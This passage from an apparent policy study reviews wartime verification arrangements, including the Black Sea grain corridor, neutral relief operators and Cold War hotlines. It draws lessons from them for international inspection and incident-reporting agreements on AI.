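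That warning showed that the corridor still depended on Russia's promise not to attack, even though UN and Turkish inspectors could replace Russian ones. Insurers stopped offering cover for new voyages. On 1 November the United Nations (2022) announced that no ships would sail the next day, and described the work without Russia as a "temporary and extraordinary measure". It is impossible to say how much longer the three delegations could have continued.

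The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, spoke to Vladimir Putin on 1 November. The next day Russia's defence minister rang his Turkish counterpart to say that exports would resume at noon, according to Erdogan's account in Michigan Public (2022). Russia said it was returning because Ukraine had guaranteed in writing that it would use the corridor only in accordance with the deal's provisions, as quoted in The Business Standard's *Russia's statement on resuming participation in Black Sea grain deal* (2022). Ukraine had already accepted those provisions in July, and it denied having made any new promise. The guarantee seems to have changed very little except to let Russia return without appearing to back down.

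The corridor had survived a direct case of spillover, although the deal's text had no provision for such a crisis. It helped that Russia was still willing to talk to people in Istanbul and Ankara, and that they could offer it a respectable way back. But the recovery was incomplete. Exports in November were 38 percent lower than in October, too large a fall for a few lost days to explain, and inspections never returned to their October rate.

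### Slower and slower

On 18 November 2022 the parties renewed the deal for another 120 days. In March 2023 Russia would accept only 60. RFE/RL's *UN Says Black Sea Grain Export Deal Extended, But Ukraine, Russia Disagree* reports that Ukraine announced a 120-day extension and Russia a 60-day one. The UN had taken Ukraine's side because the original text provided for 120-day renewals, as Reuters' *UN backs Turkey, Ukraine in call for 120-day grain deal rollover* (2023) reported. In May Russia agreed to 60 more days.

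Two 60-day terms end at about the same time as one 120-day term, so Ukraine lost no sailing days through the change. But Russia gained an extra deadline, and shippers, who had to book vessels weeks ahead, now had to plan for a possible closure of the corridor in May as well as in July.

Russia had also begun to restrict the corridor from within. After 29 April no ship got permission to sail to Pivdennyi, which had handled 27 percent of the voyages but more than a third of the cargo. At the start of June the United Nations (2023) said that Russia had told the centre it would limit registrations for the port. A UN spokesman told Polityuk (2023), in *Ukraine Says Russia Again Blocking Black Sea Grain Export Deal*, that the restriction would last until all parties agreed to let Russian ammonia through. Ukraine's infrastructure ministry said that Russia had blocked registration for every port.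 If so, the total block did not last, since the centre kept approving ships for Odesa and Chornomorsk until late June.

On 15 June, 42 applications were waiting. The centre approved its last new ships on 27 June. By 15 July only one ship remained in the scheme, the TQ Samsun, which was loading at Odesa, while 29 others waited in Turkish waters for approval they never received. The deal was still legally in force, but judged by whether both sides were carrying out the task, it had failed almost three weeks before it expired.

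### Russia's reasons and the replies

On 4 July the Russian government set out five demands in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the Istanbul agreements* (2023). It wanted foreign governments and companies to:

- reconnect Rosselkhozbank, Russia's state agricultural bank, to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments;
- resume sales of spare parts for farm machinery;
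- reopen the ammonia pipeline from Togliatti in Russia to the Ukrainian coast;
- restore normal shipping and insurance;
- release the frozen assets of Russian companies.

The UN came closest to meeting the demand about the bank. The United Nations' *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) says that UN officials had arranged a separate payment route through the American bank JP Morgan and had worked out a proposal with the European Commission for a subsidiary of Rosselkhozbank to rejoin SWIFT. António Guterres, the secretary-general, put this proposal to Putin in a letter meant to save the corridor, and said that it "went unheeded". Moscow called the subsidiary plan unworkable and another empty promise.

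Russia's complaint about the pipeline had some basis. The grain deal was supposed to allow ammonia exports, but no ammonia left Ukraine in the whole year. Before the war, Russia had pumped about 2 million tons a year through the pipeline. But the ministry was wrong to claim that both Istanbul agreements provided for reopening it, because they mention ammonia but not the pipeline. On 5 June an explosion damaged the pipeline. Russia blamed Ukraine, while the UN confirmed only that there were reports of damage. Russia had stopped ships from going to Pivdennyi five weeks earlier, so the explosion cannot explain that decision.

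Russia made its own accusation of linkage on the day it withdrew. Its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) complained that Ukraine and the UN had used the pipeline as a bargaining chip to get more ports, more kinds of cargo and more inspections. Ukraine had indeed proposed adding ports in the Mykolaiv region the previous November. If the rest of the accusation is true, both sides were holding back one part of the deal to gain something in another.

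On trade more generally, each account was partly right. In its statement, Russia described payments, insurance, transport and spare parts as completely blocked. Guterres listed American and British licences for trade in food and fertiliser, an exemption in EU law, and the release of more than 70 percent of the frozen fertiliser-company assets that Russia had listed. Russian grain exports hit a record in the 2022–23 season. Yet Guterres admitted that some obstacles remained. In October 2022 his trade chief, Rebeca Grynspan, had told the Security Council that companies were still avoiding Russian food and fertiliser even where sanctions allowed the trade. Russia's example of its donated fertiliser is also hard to dismiss. It had offered poor countries 262,000 tons that was stuck in European ports, and after ten months only 54,000 tons had reached them.

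Russia also objected that a deal meant to relieve hunger was feeding rich countries. It put the share going to countries with high or above-average incomes at "more than 70 percent", although the tonnages it cited work out to 80 percent. UN figures broadly support the objection, with 90 percent of the corn and 60 percent of the wheat going to high-income and upper-middle-income countries. The agreement did not specify where the grain should go, and the UN argued that grain sold anywhere lowers prices for everyone. According to the United Nations' *Note to correspondents on the agreements to facilitate exports of agricultural products* (2023), the least developed countries were receiving about a fifth of the wheat, much as before the war. But lower-middle-income countries, which had bought 54 percent of Ukraine's wheat before the war, took only 34 percent of the wheat shipped through the corridor.

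Finally, Russia accused Ukraine of using the corridor and its ports as cover for attacks, but named no particular attack in its July statement. The UN had already contradicted the most specific version of the charge, which concerned Sevastopol.

Ukraine's military intelligence service released a document that offers a simpler explanation. The Ukrainian news site Babel described it as a secret Russian report for the Kremlin's leadership. According to the document, Russian officials in Istanbul considered their main task to be cutting Ukraine's exports as far as possible. They delayed registrations, asked for extra papers, tightened inspections and reduced the number of teams. They kept 46 ships out of the scheme and held up 303 others for a combined 342 days. Ukrainian intelligence officers concluded that Russia had planned the deal's failure in advance.

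This claim comes from one side in a war, and the service had an obvious interest in publishing it. The document's figures for the fall in exports between October and November match the UN's, but those were public, so a forger could have copied them. UN records independently confirm the unapproved applications, the closure of Pivdennyi and the decline in inspections, but they cannot confirm the motive. Even if the obstruction was deliberate, Russia could still have had a real grievance. It may have slowed the ships because it wanted concessions on its bank and its ammonia, and it may also have been glad to see Ukraine earn less.

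### After 17 July 2023

Russia gave notice on 17 July, the last day of the term. It withdrew its guarantees of safe navigation and announced the closure of the Istanbul centre. It said it would consider returning once it saw concrete results on its own exports.

Two days later Russian missiles and drones hit grain and oil terminals in Odesa. In less than a week, ships that both sides had promised to protect had also become potential targets. Russia declared that from 20 July it would regard any ship bound for a Ukrainian port as a possible carrier of military cargo, and Ukraine issued a similar warning about ships heading for Russian ports.

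Ukraine then opened its own route, which ran close to the coast and into Romanian waters. The container ship Joseph Schulte was the first to use it, leaving Odesa on 16 August. Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members, later began to patrol the route and clear mines from it. Between the end of the deal and the end of December, Ukraine moved 13 million tons by sea on 430 ships. Counted from the day the Joseph Schulte sailed, that is close to 3 million tons a month, about the same as the corridor's average, though the two totals may not count the same kinds of cargo.

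The new route was more dangerous. By mid-October Russian attacks had destroyed 300,000 tons of grain in Ukraine's ports and hit six civilian ships. In November a missile struck a ship entering Pivdennyi and killed the port pilot. But the route did not depend on Russian approval, so Russia could no longer slow traffic by leaving an application unanswered.

The memorandum on Russian exports stayed in force for two years after the corridor closed. Guterres argued that Russia, by closing the corridor, had abandoned its promise under the memorandum to facilitate exports from Ukrainian ports, but the UN continued to carry out its side. UNCTAD's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Russian Federation* (2025) records the last consultation in Geneva on 11 July 2025 and describes the talks over the three years as constructive. Africanews' *UN-Russia agricultural export memorandum will not be extended*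 (2025) reported that Russia declined to renew, blaming the continuing growth of Western sanctions. The memorandum lasted its full term, perhaps because it required so little of either party.

### The design choices that mattered

The arrangements in Istanbul probably did more to keep the corridor open than the separate signatures, which got the most attention in July 2022. Russians and Ukrainians could do the work without dealing with each other directly, and when Russia walked out it still had Turkish and UN officials to talk to. Limiting inspections to a search for weapons and stowaways also helped, because such a search has a clear end and gives away few secrets.

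The deal's short term is harder to judge. It gave Russia regular chances to threaten to leave. But by Fearon's argument about long futures, Russia might have bargained much harder, or refused to sign, if the deal had been meant to last for years. A few months of exports at a time may have been the most Ukraine could get.

The most damaging weakness was in the approval of ships. The deal renewed automatically unless a party objected, but a ship could not move until every party had agreed. A government that wanted to undermine the deal could therefore hold up shipments by doing nothing and blame the delay on paperwork, without publicly ending the deal and taking the blame for higher bread prices.

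The parties could have agreed that a ship would count as registered after, say, three days unless a delegation objected in writing and gave a reason, and they could have fixed a minimum number of inspection teams. These rules would have made it harder for Russia to obstruct the corridor while claiming to honour it, though Russia could still have stopped ships by threatening them with its navy and missiles. Russia might not have signed on those terms, since its control over each ship may have been what made the deal acceptable to it.

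Joint inspection of AI models would have the same weakness. Inspectors need visas, appointments and access to buildings, and a host that had lost interest could delay all of these without refusing a visit. Incident alerts are less vulnerable to such delays, because a government can send a warning without the other side's permission. However, alerts would be harder to replace than the corridor. Ukraine was able to replace the corridor with its own route, but a government that stopped receiving its rival's warnings would have to rely on its own intelligence and press reports.

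## Neutral operators and inspectors between enemies at war

When Russia withdrew from the Black Sea grain corridor in October 2022, other inspectors could take over its share of the inspections, but they could not replace its promise not to attack the ships. Neutral operators in other wars could not replace such promises either, though some had more to bargain with than others.

A neutral operator works between enemies who have agreed on a task but do not want to deal with each other. Each side tells the operator what it is doing, such as which ship is sailing and what it carries. The operator's staff check this against what they find and tell both sides about any mismatch, so neither has to take the other's word. They also carry questions and complaints between the two sides so that the enemies do not have to meet.

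Neutrals can help with some disputes more than others. Stibbe (2019) writes in *Negotiating and Mediating Conduct of War* that enemies in the First World War could negotiate continuously on only two matters: the care of wounded soldiers and the treatment of prisoners. He attributes this largely to self-interest, since captors wanted prisoners healthy enough to work. Governments would not discuss espionage at all, because that meant admitting to their own. They also could not settle their dispute over German killings of Belgian civilians, because they disagreed about whether Belgian civilians had attacked German troops first. A neutral with people on site can help establish what happened, but it can do very little about an event that a government will not admit to. An accident involving a military or intelligence agency's AI system might well be such an event.

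### Food for occupied Belgium, 1914–1919

Before the First World War, Belgium imported about three quarters of its grain. By the autumn of 1914, Germany had occupied most of the country and Britain was blockading it. Each held the other responsible for feeding the population. In October, Herbert Hoover, an American mining engineer living in London, set up the Commission for Relief in Belgium. The German governor-general promised in writing that his troops would not requisition imported food, and Britain agreed to let the food through its blockade as long as only civilians received it.

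The commission's ships unloaded at Rotterdam, in the neutral Netherlands, and barges took the food into Belgium, where local committees distributed it. A few dozen American volunteers, many of them students from Oxford, checked the stocks in mills and warehouses and investigated reports that food was reaching German soldiers. In 1915 the commission extended its work to about two million people in occupied northern France. Over the war it delivered more than five million tons of food, and the British, French and later American governments paid for most of it.

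The hardest dispute was over food grown in Belgium. If the Germans took the local harvest and the neutrals replaced it with imports, Britain would in effect be feeding the German army. At Britain's insistence, Germany agreed in 1915 to leave the bread grain to the Belgians. Later agreements covered other foods, though German units and dealers kept taking or buying some of them.

Hoover could credibly threaten to stop the food, because it arrived one shipload at a time. If he had stopped it, Germany would have had to feed some seven million Belgians or risk a revolt behind its front line. He had much less influence at sea. German submarines sank several relief ships despite the large markings on their hulls, and the commission could only protest and negotiate safer routes.

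In February 1917 the United States broke off relations with Germany, and in April it declared war. The American inspectors were no longer neutral, so they left that spring, and a committee of Spaniards and Dutchmen took over their work inside Belgium. Spanish and Dutch diplomats had been patrons of the relief effort for years and already knew the German and Belgian officials. Hoover's commission kept buying and shipping the food from outside until 1919, even though its leaders were now citizens of a country at war with Germany. The handover was fairly simple because only the inspections in occupied territory needed neutral staff.

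### Swedish ships to Greece, 1942–1945

The Axis powers occupied Greece in 1941 and Britain blockaded it. Tens of thousands of people starved during the following winter. Britain agreed to relax the blockade in early 1942, and that summer the two sides accepted a Swedish-run relief scheme. Swedish ships would carry about 15,000 tons of wheat a month, most of it a gift from Canada, and both sides would let them pass. The Axis governments promised to keep the imported food for Greek civilians, and to leave local produce to the Greeks or replace what their troops ate.

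A commission of Swedes and Swiss, working with the Red Cross, supervised distribution from Athens and sent delegates into the provinces. The first ships arrived around the start of September 1942. At the agreed rate, shipments would have brought roughly 390,000 tons of wheat by the time the Germans left the mainland in October 1944, along with other foods such as pulses and milk. The relief agency of the new United Nations took over in 1945.

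The occupiers kept their promise about imported wheat better than their promise about local produce. They continued to take olive oil and other crops, and the commission had to haggle over what they owed in return. As the guerrilla war spread, German commanders also withheld food from mountain villages they suspected of helping the resistance. The commission could protest, and in theory Britain could stop the ships. But stopping them would have starved the Greeks long before it hurt the German army, so the threat was weaker than it looked. Hoover's threat to the Germans in Belgium had the same flaw, and he never had to carry it out.

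### The Iran–Iraq moratorium, 1984–1985

In June 1984, nearly four years into their war, Iran and Iraq each promised the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to stop deliberate attacks on purely civilian areas. They made these promises to him, not to each other. The UN sent one team to Baghdad and one to Tehran, each with three military officers and one civilian official. When a government complained of an attack, the team in its capital could visit the site and report to New York.

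The moratorium lasted almost nine months. It did not restrict the rest of the war, including the ground fighting and the attacks on tankers in the Gulf. Iraq worried that Iran would assemble troops in the protected towns near the border. Iraq was also dissatisfied because it wanted to end the whole war, and limits that made the war easier for Iran to bear did not help.

On 4 March 1985 Iraqi aircraft attacked a steel plant at Ahvaz and an unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran shelled the Iraqi city of Basra the next day, and within days both sides were bombing cities. The terms covered "purely civilian" areas, and an industrial site is not obviously one, so the first strikes did not clearly violate them. The Russian strike on Odesa in 2022 was similarly ambiguous. The eight inspectors could only write reports and had no power to stop the attacks. The teams stayed in the two capitals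 until 1988, long after the promise they had come to check had collapsed.

Better evidence would probably not have saved the moratorium. In the same war, UN specialists examined Iranian casualties and confirmed in 1984 that someone had used mustard gas and a nerve agent. In 1986 they named Iraqi forces as the users, and the Security Council condemned the attacks. The investigators were competent and their findings clear, but the major powers did not want Iraq to lose, and Iraq went on using chemical weapons until the war ended.

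### Yemen, where clearance was not enough

The UN Verification and Inspection Mechanism for Yemen began work in 2016. A Saudi-led coalition was trying to keep weapons out by blockading ports held by the Houthis, the movement that had seized Yemen's capital. Yemen's internationally recognised government asked the UN to check commercial cargoes so that food and fuel could still get in. Shipping companies send their documents to UN staff in Djibouti, who can inspect a ship before clearing it.

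The coalition kept its warships in place and required ships cleared by the UN to get its permission too. Some fuel tankers waited weeks or months after the UN had cleared them. In November 2017, after the Houthis fired a missile at Riyadh, the coalition temporarily closed the ports altogether. The UN could tell the coalition that a ship carried no weapons, but it could not make the coalition let the ship through. Holding back fuel also put pressure on the Houthis, so the coalition had a reason to delay tankers even when inspectors found no weapons.

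### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The newest attempt is a UN plan to ship fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz, and no ship has sailed under it yet. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran closed the strait, the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. About a third of the world's traded fertiliser normally passes through it. On 27 March the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a task force to design a safe route for fertiliser and its raw materials. Jorge Moreira da Silva, who runs the UN's project services office, UNOPS, leads the task force. Dujarric (2026), in *Note to Correspondents*, named the UN's schemes for Yemen, the Black Sea and Gaza as models.

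He said in April that his staff could start within seven days of an agreement. They had found monitors and built a digital platform for registering ships. "We are missing a political deal," he told Bennett and Warsi (*UN official warns Strait of Hormuz dispute is disrupting global food supply*). By then the United States had begun its own blockade of Iranian ports (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Diplomatic push underway on Hormuz fertiliser proposal*).

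On 24 July he presented the finished plan to the public in *It is time for a confidence-building Operational Mechanism*. Its main steps are:

- **Registration.** A shipping company applies to a coordination centre in the Omani port of Salalah.
- **Deconfliction.** The centre's members meet daily to review requests and give each ship a route that keeps it away from military activity.
- **Monitoring.** UN staff at the Gulf ports watch the loading, and the centre tracks the ship through the strait.
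- **Verification.** If a member state has doubts about a ship, it can ask for a further inspection.

According to *As confusion reigns over Hormuz talks* (Hancock, 2026), Omani port officials would carry out the extra inspections while UN monitors watched, and the members would see the results before the ship continued. The centre would also publish weekly reports. Inspections were mandatory in the Black Sea, and making them optional would remove one easy way to obstruct the scheme, though a government could still slow traffic by requesting too many.

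The plan is small. Geo News' *Failure to activate Hormuz fertiliser plan could trigger food crisis* (2026) quotes Moreira da Silva as saying five ships a day would be enough to supply the countries in greatest need. In the week before he published the plan, about five ships in total were crossing the Strait of Hormuz each day, compared with nearly 130 before the war.

By early December neither Washington nor Tehran had accepted it. Moreira da Silva was still appealing to both governments on 14 November (Gulf News, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*). Attacks on ships in the strait had meanwhile risen to their highest level of the war, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). On 2 December the strait was still closed to normal traffic, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said five tankers had struck mines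 the day before (Al-Monitor, *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine*, 2026).

Guterres said in August that all the parties knew in detail how the plan would work, according to the United Nations transcript *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on Upholding Navigational Rights and Freedoms*. Neither government seems to have explained publicly why it still held out, and Moreira da Silva declined to name the sticking points. The two governments' positions on the strait suggest some reasons.

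Iran uses the closure as leverage. It wants Washington to lift the naval blockade and end the war before normal shipping resumes, and in August it added compensation and an end to sanctions to its conditions, according to MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026). Letting fertiliser through would give up a little of that leverage for nothing. Iran also wants lasting control of the strait. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the strait belonged to Iran and Oman and that its management would not go back to the old system, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Iran's Araghchi says no nuclear talks unless interim deal is implemented*. RTHK (2026) reported that Iran intended to charge fees. A free UN service based in Oman would compete with the one Iran hoped to run.

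The United States probably objects for the opposite reason. Washington holds that ships have a right to use the strait, so registering them could look like admitting that they need permission. Asked about the plan in October, the State Department neither accepted nor rejected it. It told Reuters, whose report Geo News carried, that the US military had helped thousands of ships through and would keep acting against Iranian attempts to disrupt navigation. Washington also wanted any talks about reopening the strait to cover Iran's nuclear programme from the start.

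The UN tried to meet both worries. In April, Moreira da Silva described a platform "to approve all the shipment" in an interview for UN News' *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By August, Guterres was stressing that the mechanism would not authorise passage or change any state's legal rights. The new wording may have made the plan less threatening, but it gave neither government a reason to want it.

The Black Sea deal had offered each side something. John Denton, who heads the International Chamber of Commerce and sits on the task force, told Hancock that the two sides in the Gulf were exchanging only escalation. The UN plan would most benefit farmers in countries such as Sudan, Nepal and Mozambique, whose governments have no say over whether it starts. The brief truce from mid-June to mid-July supports this reading. Some shipping resumed, but fertiliser made up a "very negligible" part of it, according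 to the International Food Policy Research Institute, a Washington research centre quoted by Geo News.

Sam Vigersky, a former American humanitarian negotiator at the UN, blames the UN's choice of starting point. In *The Easy Win That Could Help Unlock the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), he argues that it should have begun with medicine and emergency food and put its humanitarian office in charge. He writes that enemies often agree to aid when they refuse everything else, and in March an Iranian ambassador had promised to "facilitate and expedite" humanitarian and agricultural shipments. Some evidence supports him, since by late August the US Navy had let more than 40 ships supporting humanitarian aid through its blockade, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. But he also cites the Black Sea grain corridor as a model of a humanitarian deal, and most of that grain was ordinary commercial cargo.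 The Iranian promise also covered agricultural goods, so if it had been firm, it should have helped the fertiliser plan too.

### What a neutral can do about a breach

| Arrangement | What the neutral staff could check | What they could do about a breach | What they could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Imported food, from port to warehouse | Hold back the next shipload | Submarine attacks on relief ships |
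| Greece | Imported food and its distribution | Protest, and bargain for replacements | Seizures of local crops |
| Iran–Iraq | Damage at bombed sites | Report to the secretary-general | New air raids |
| Yemen | Cargoes and their papers | Refuse to clear a ship | Long delays for cleared ships |
| Hormuz (proposed) | Loading, route and, on request, cargo | Share the findings with all members | Mines, attacks and blockades |

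None of these operators could use force or impose a fine. When Rudaw asked the UN's spokesman whether the Hormuz plan depended on Iran's consent, he replied that it was "not a peace-enforcing mechanism". The differences between the cases come mostly from what else the neutral party controlled. Hoover controlled food that Germany wanted the Belgians to have, while the UN teams in Baghdad and Tehran had nothing to withhold that either government valued.

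In the repeated game, inspectors reduce the gain from cheating when they detect it sooner. They can also prevent a false accusation from ending a deal that both sides are keeping. But they increase the future loss from cheating only if they can withhold something from the cheater, or if their reports persuade someone else to do so. In 1985, the reports did not persuade anyone with enough influence over Iraq to use it.

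Reports probably mattered more in Belgium, because both sides cared what Americans thought of them while the United States was still neutral. A report that a country had broken an AI agreement would need a similar audience, perhaps the governments that buy AI services from both countries. If they refused to buy from a country that hid its accidents, that country would lose sales when inspectors reported a hidden accident. That would be a form of linkage, though, and a trade quarrel could then damage the safety deal.

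### Who could do this for AI

The easiest job for a neutral would be to keep a record of incident notices. Each government would send its warnings directly to the other and copy them to an office in a third country, which would log when each one arrived. If an incident later became public, the log would show whether a warning had come and how late it was. The office would need secure computers and discreet staff, but no access to model weights. Switzerland would be a natural host, since it represented American interests in Tehran for decades after the United States and Iran broke off relations in 1980. Singapore is another candidate, because it has an AI safety institute and working ties with both Washington and Beijing. The office would be an obvious target for spies, because it would hold both countries' incident notices.

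Checking whether a notice was true would be far harder. In 1984 a UN officer could see the damage in a bombed street. The evidence of an AI accident is mostly in computer logs, which the owner can alter or withhold before anyone arrives. A neutral inspector would do best with accidents that cross a border, because the victim has logs too. In the Medicare breach, for example, an investigator could have compared the Australian portal's records with OpenAI's. If a model misbehaved entirely inside its developer's data centre, an investigator would have only the developer's records.

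The existing international bodies are not set up for this work. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its job is to summarise research, and its mandate excludes military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has experience protecting secrets and dealing with reluctant hosts, but its inspectors are trained to track uranium and plutonium. UNOPS can have monitors in a port within days, but it would have to recruit almost all the staff it needed to investigate a model.

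Finding those people would be difficult. Hoover's volunteers needed to be honest and count sacks accurately. An AI inspector needs to understand the most advanced systems. Most people with that knowledge have worked for American or Chinese developers or for governments allied with one side, and each government could reasonably suspect people who had worked for the other side. A neutral laboratory would also need advanced chips of its own, and American companies design most of them. Beijing would know that Washington could limit the laboratory's work by refusing an export licence.

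A neutral can also stop being neutral, as the United States did in 1917. Singapore or Switzerland might be pressed to join sanctions against China, or might depend so heavily on American technology that Beijing no longer trusted the host's staff. The Belgian scheme continued because Spain and the Netherlands were already involved. An AI agreement could name a second host from the beginning and include its staff in the routine work, which would cost little and avoid having to find a replacement during a crisis.

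Hoover's method might suit the exchange of AI testing methods. Each government could give its methods to a neutral office in instalments, and the office would release both sides' instalments at the same time. A government that stopped contributing would stop receiving. The office would need experts to judge the methods, or a government could submit worthless ones to keep receiving the other side's. The same rule would be dangerous for incident alerts, because a government denied a warning as punishment could mistake an accident for an attack.

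## Hotlines and incident notices between hostile governments

Governments can warn each other directly through a notification channel, an agreed line for reporting a defined kind of event. India and Pakistan agreed on one in 2007 for accidents involving nuclear weapons. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) covers some parts of a channel in detail and omits others.

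| Part of the channel | What it settles | The 2007 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | What a government must report | A nuclear weapon accident that risks fallout across the border or nuclear war |
| Message format | What the message contains | "Relevant information", in no set form |
| Staffed desk | Who receives it | The two foreign secretaries or the two heads of military operations, by hotline |
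| Deadline | How soon it must go out | Immediately |
| Duty to answer | Whether the receiver must reply | None |
| Regular review | When the two sides discuss how the channel is working | Only when both agree to meet |

The agreement also forbids either side from passing the information to a third country without consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is at stake. This restriction probably makes it easier to admit an accident.

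Even a warning sent in good faith can fail if it has no direct route to the office that needs it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. For reasons still unknown, the notice never got to the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw an unexplained missile, and Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, think a line to the right office would have prevented the scare.

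### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated, so leaders had a written text and a little time to think. A later agreement added fax machines for maps and charts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Operators tested it every hour, often with passages of literature. The governments promised to deliver messages promptly to their leaders but did not promise to reply.

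Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He and Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, because Soviet ships were following the carriers and their crews might have expected an attack. Two days later Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

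During the war of October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon used the hotline to argue over a failing ceasefire. The most dangerous exchange of the war took place outside the hotline. On 24 October the Soviet ambassador gave Henry Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev threatened to act alone in the Middle East. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. It sent Moscow no explanation, because Nixon's advisers wanted the Soviets to notice the alert and worry about it.

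The hotline therefore worked when a leader wanted to be understood, but leaders did not use it when they wanted to frighten each other. In both wars the Americans and Soviets backed opposite sides but did not fight each other, so nobody knows how well the hotline would have worked in a war between them.

### A duty to report nuclear accidents

The hotline let leaders talk but didn't oblige them to. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) required each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. The agreement has no end date, and it assigns urgent messages to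 the hotline.

The word "unexplained" is useful because it lets a government send a warning without finishing an investigation or admitting fault. But the sender decides whether an incident creates a risk of war, so the receiver may never learn of incidents the sender judged harmless.

Two Soviet accidents in 1986 suggest when a government is likely to report an accident. In April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and Moscow said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. The 1971 agreement did not cover power stations. In October an explosion crippled the K-219, a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about it before the Soviet press reported it. Criticism over Chernobyl may have made him more open. He also had little left to hide, since the submarine had surfaced where American aircraft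 could photograph it.

### The navies' own agreement

By the late 1960s Soviet and American warships were aiming weapons at each other, dazzling crews with searchlights and steering into each other's path. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow took more than two years to accept.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. Complaints went through naval attachés, the officers who represent their navy at an embassy. Once a year, delegations led by admirals met in Washington or Moscow to review the past year's incidents.

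The first review, in May 1973, began with a lie about lost luggage (Winkler, 2016). An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's bags, but when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where they were, his American counterpart, Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, told him the Americans had not finished searching them. Weinel could not later explain why he said this. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people what an honest man Weinel was. The two delegations went on to extend the agreement to protect merchant ships from mock attacks.

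The Soviet navy had its own reasons to maintain the agreement. In a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Winkler describes a Soviet captain who told an American delegate that young officers now commanded powerful new ships and might not handle them safely. Winkler also suspects a motive of prestige, since the navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services but was the only one that dealt regularly with its American counterpart.

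The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the reviews under strain. In April 1980 the US Navy sent the Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the Americans complained of eight violations in about two weeks. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, warned that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate, and pointed out that the review was the place to complain about violations. He prevailed, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

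The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued with simpler hospitality, and in 1981 the Soviet visitors' sightseeing included a hardware store in Virginia. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

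In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an observation mission. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, then banned social events at the naval review due in Washington that year. The Soviets withdrew, and the review did not take place as planned. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* complained that he had overridden the Navy's protests without consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

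The Soviets had accepted reduced hospitality since 1980, so the dinners alone hardly explain their decision. The Americans had declined invitations as guests in 1980, but in 1985 the American host withdrew invitations over a killing for which Moscow refused to apologise. If the Soviet delegation had come, it might have seemed to accept the rebuke. Officers on both sides had protected the agreement for years, but one minister could still stop them from meeting.

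John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement. The rules outlasted the quarrel and the reviews resumed. American and Russian officers were still holding them in 2021, according to the US Navy. But the rules covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea.

### Centres for everyday messages

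In the early 1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed joint centres where American and Soviet officials would discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. Soviet negotiators insisted on something narrower, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers agreed in 1987 mostly pass on notices that other treaties require. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

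This routine traffic includes notices required by a 1988 agreement on missile tests. At least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, each side sends the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. An official can fill in such a notice without asking a minister. Staff are on duty around the clock, and the two centres test the line every two hours.

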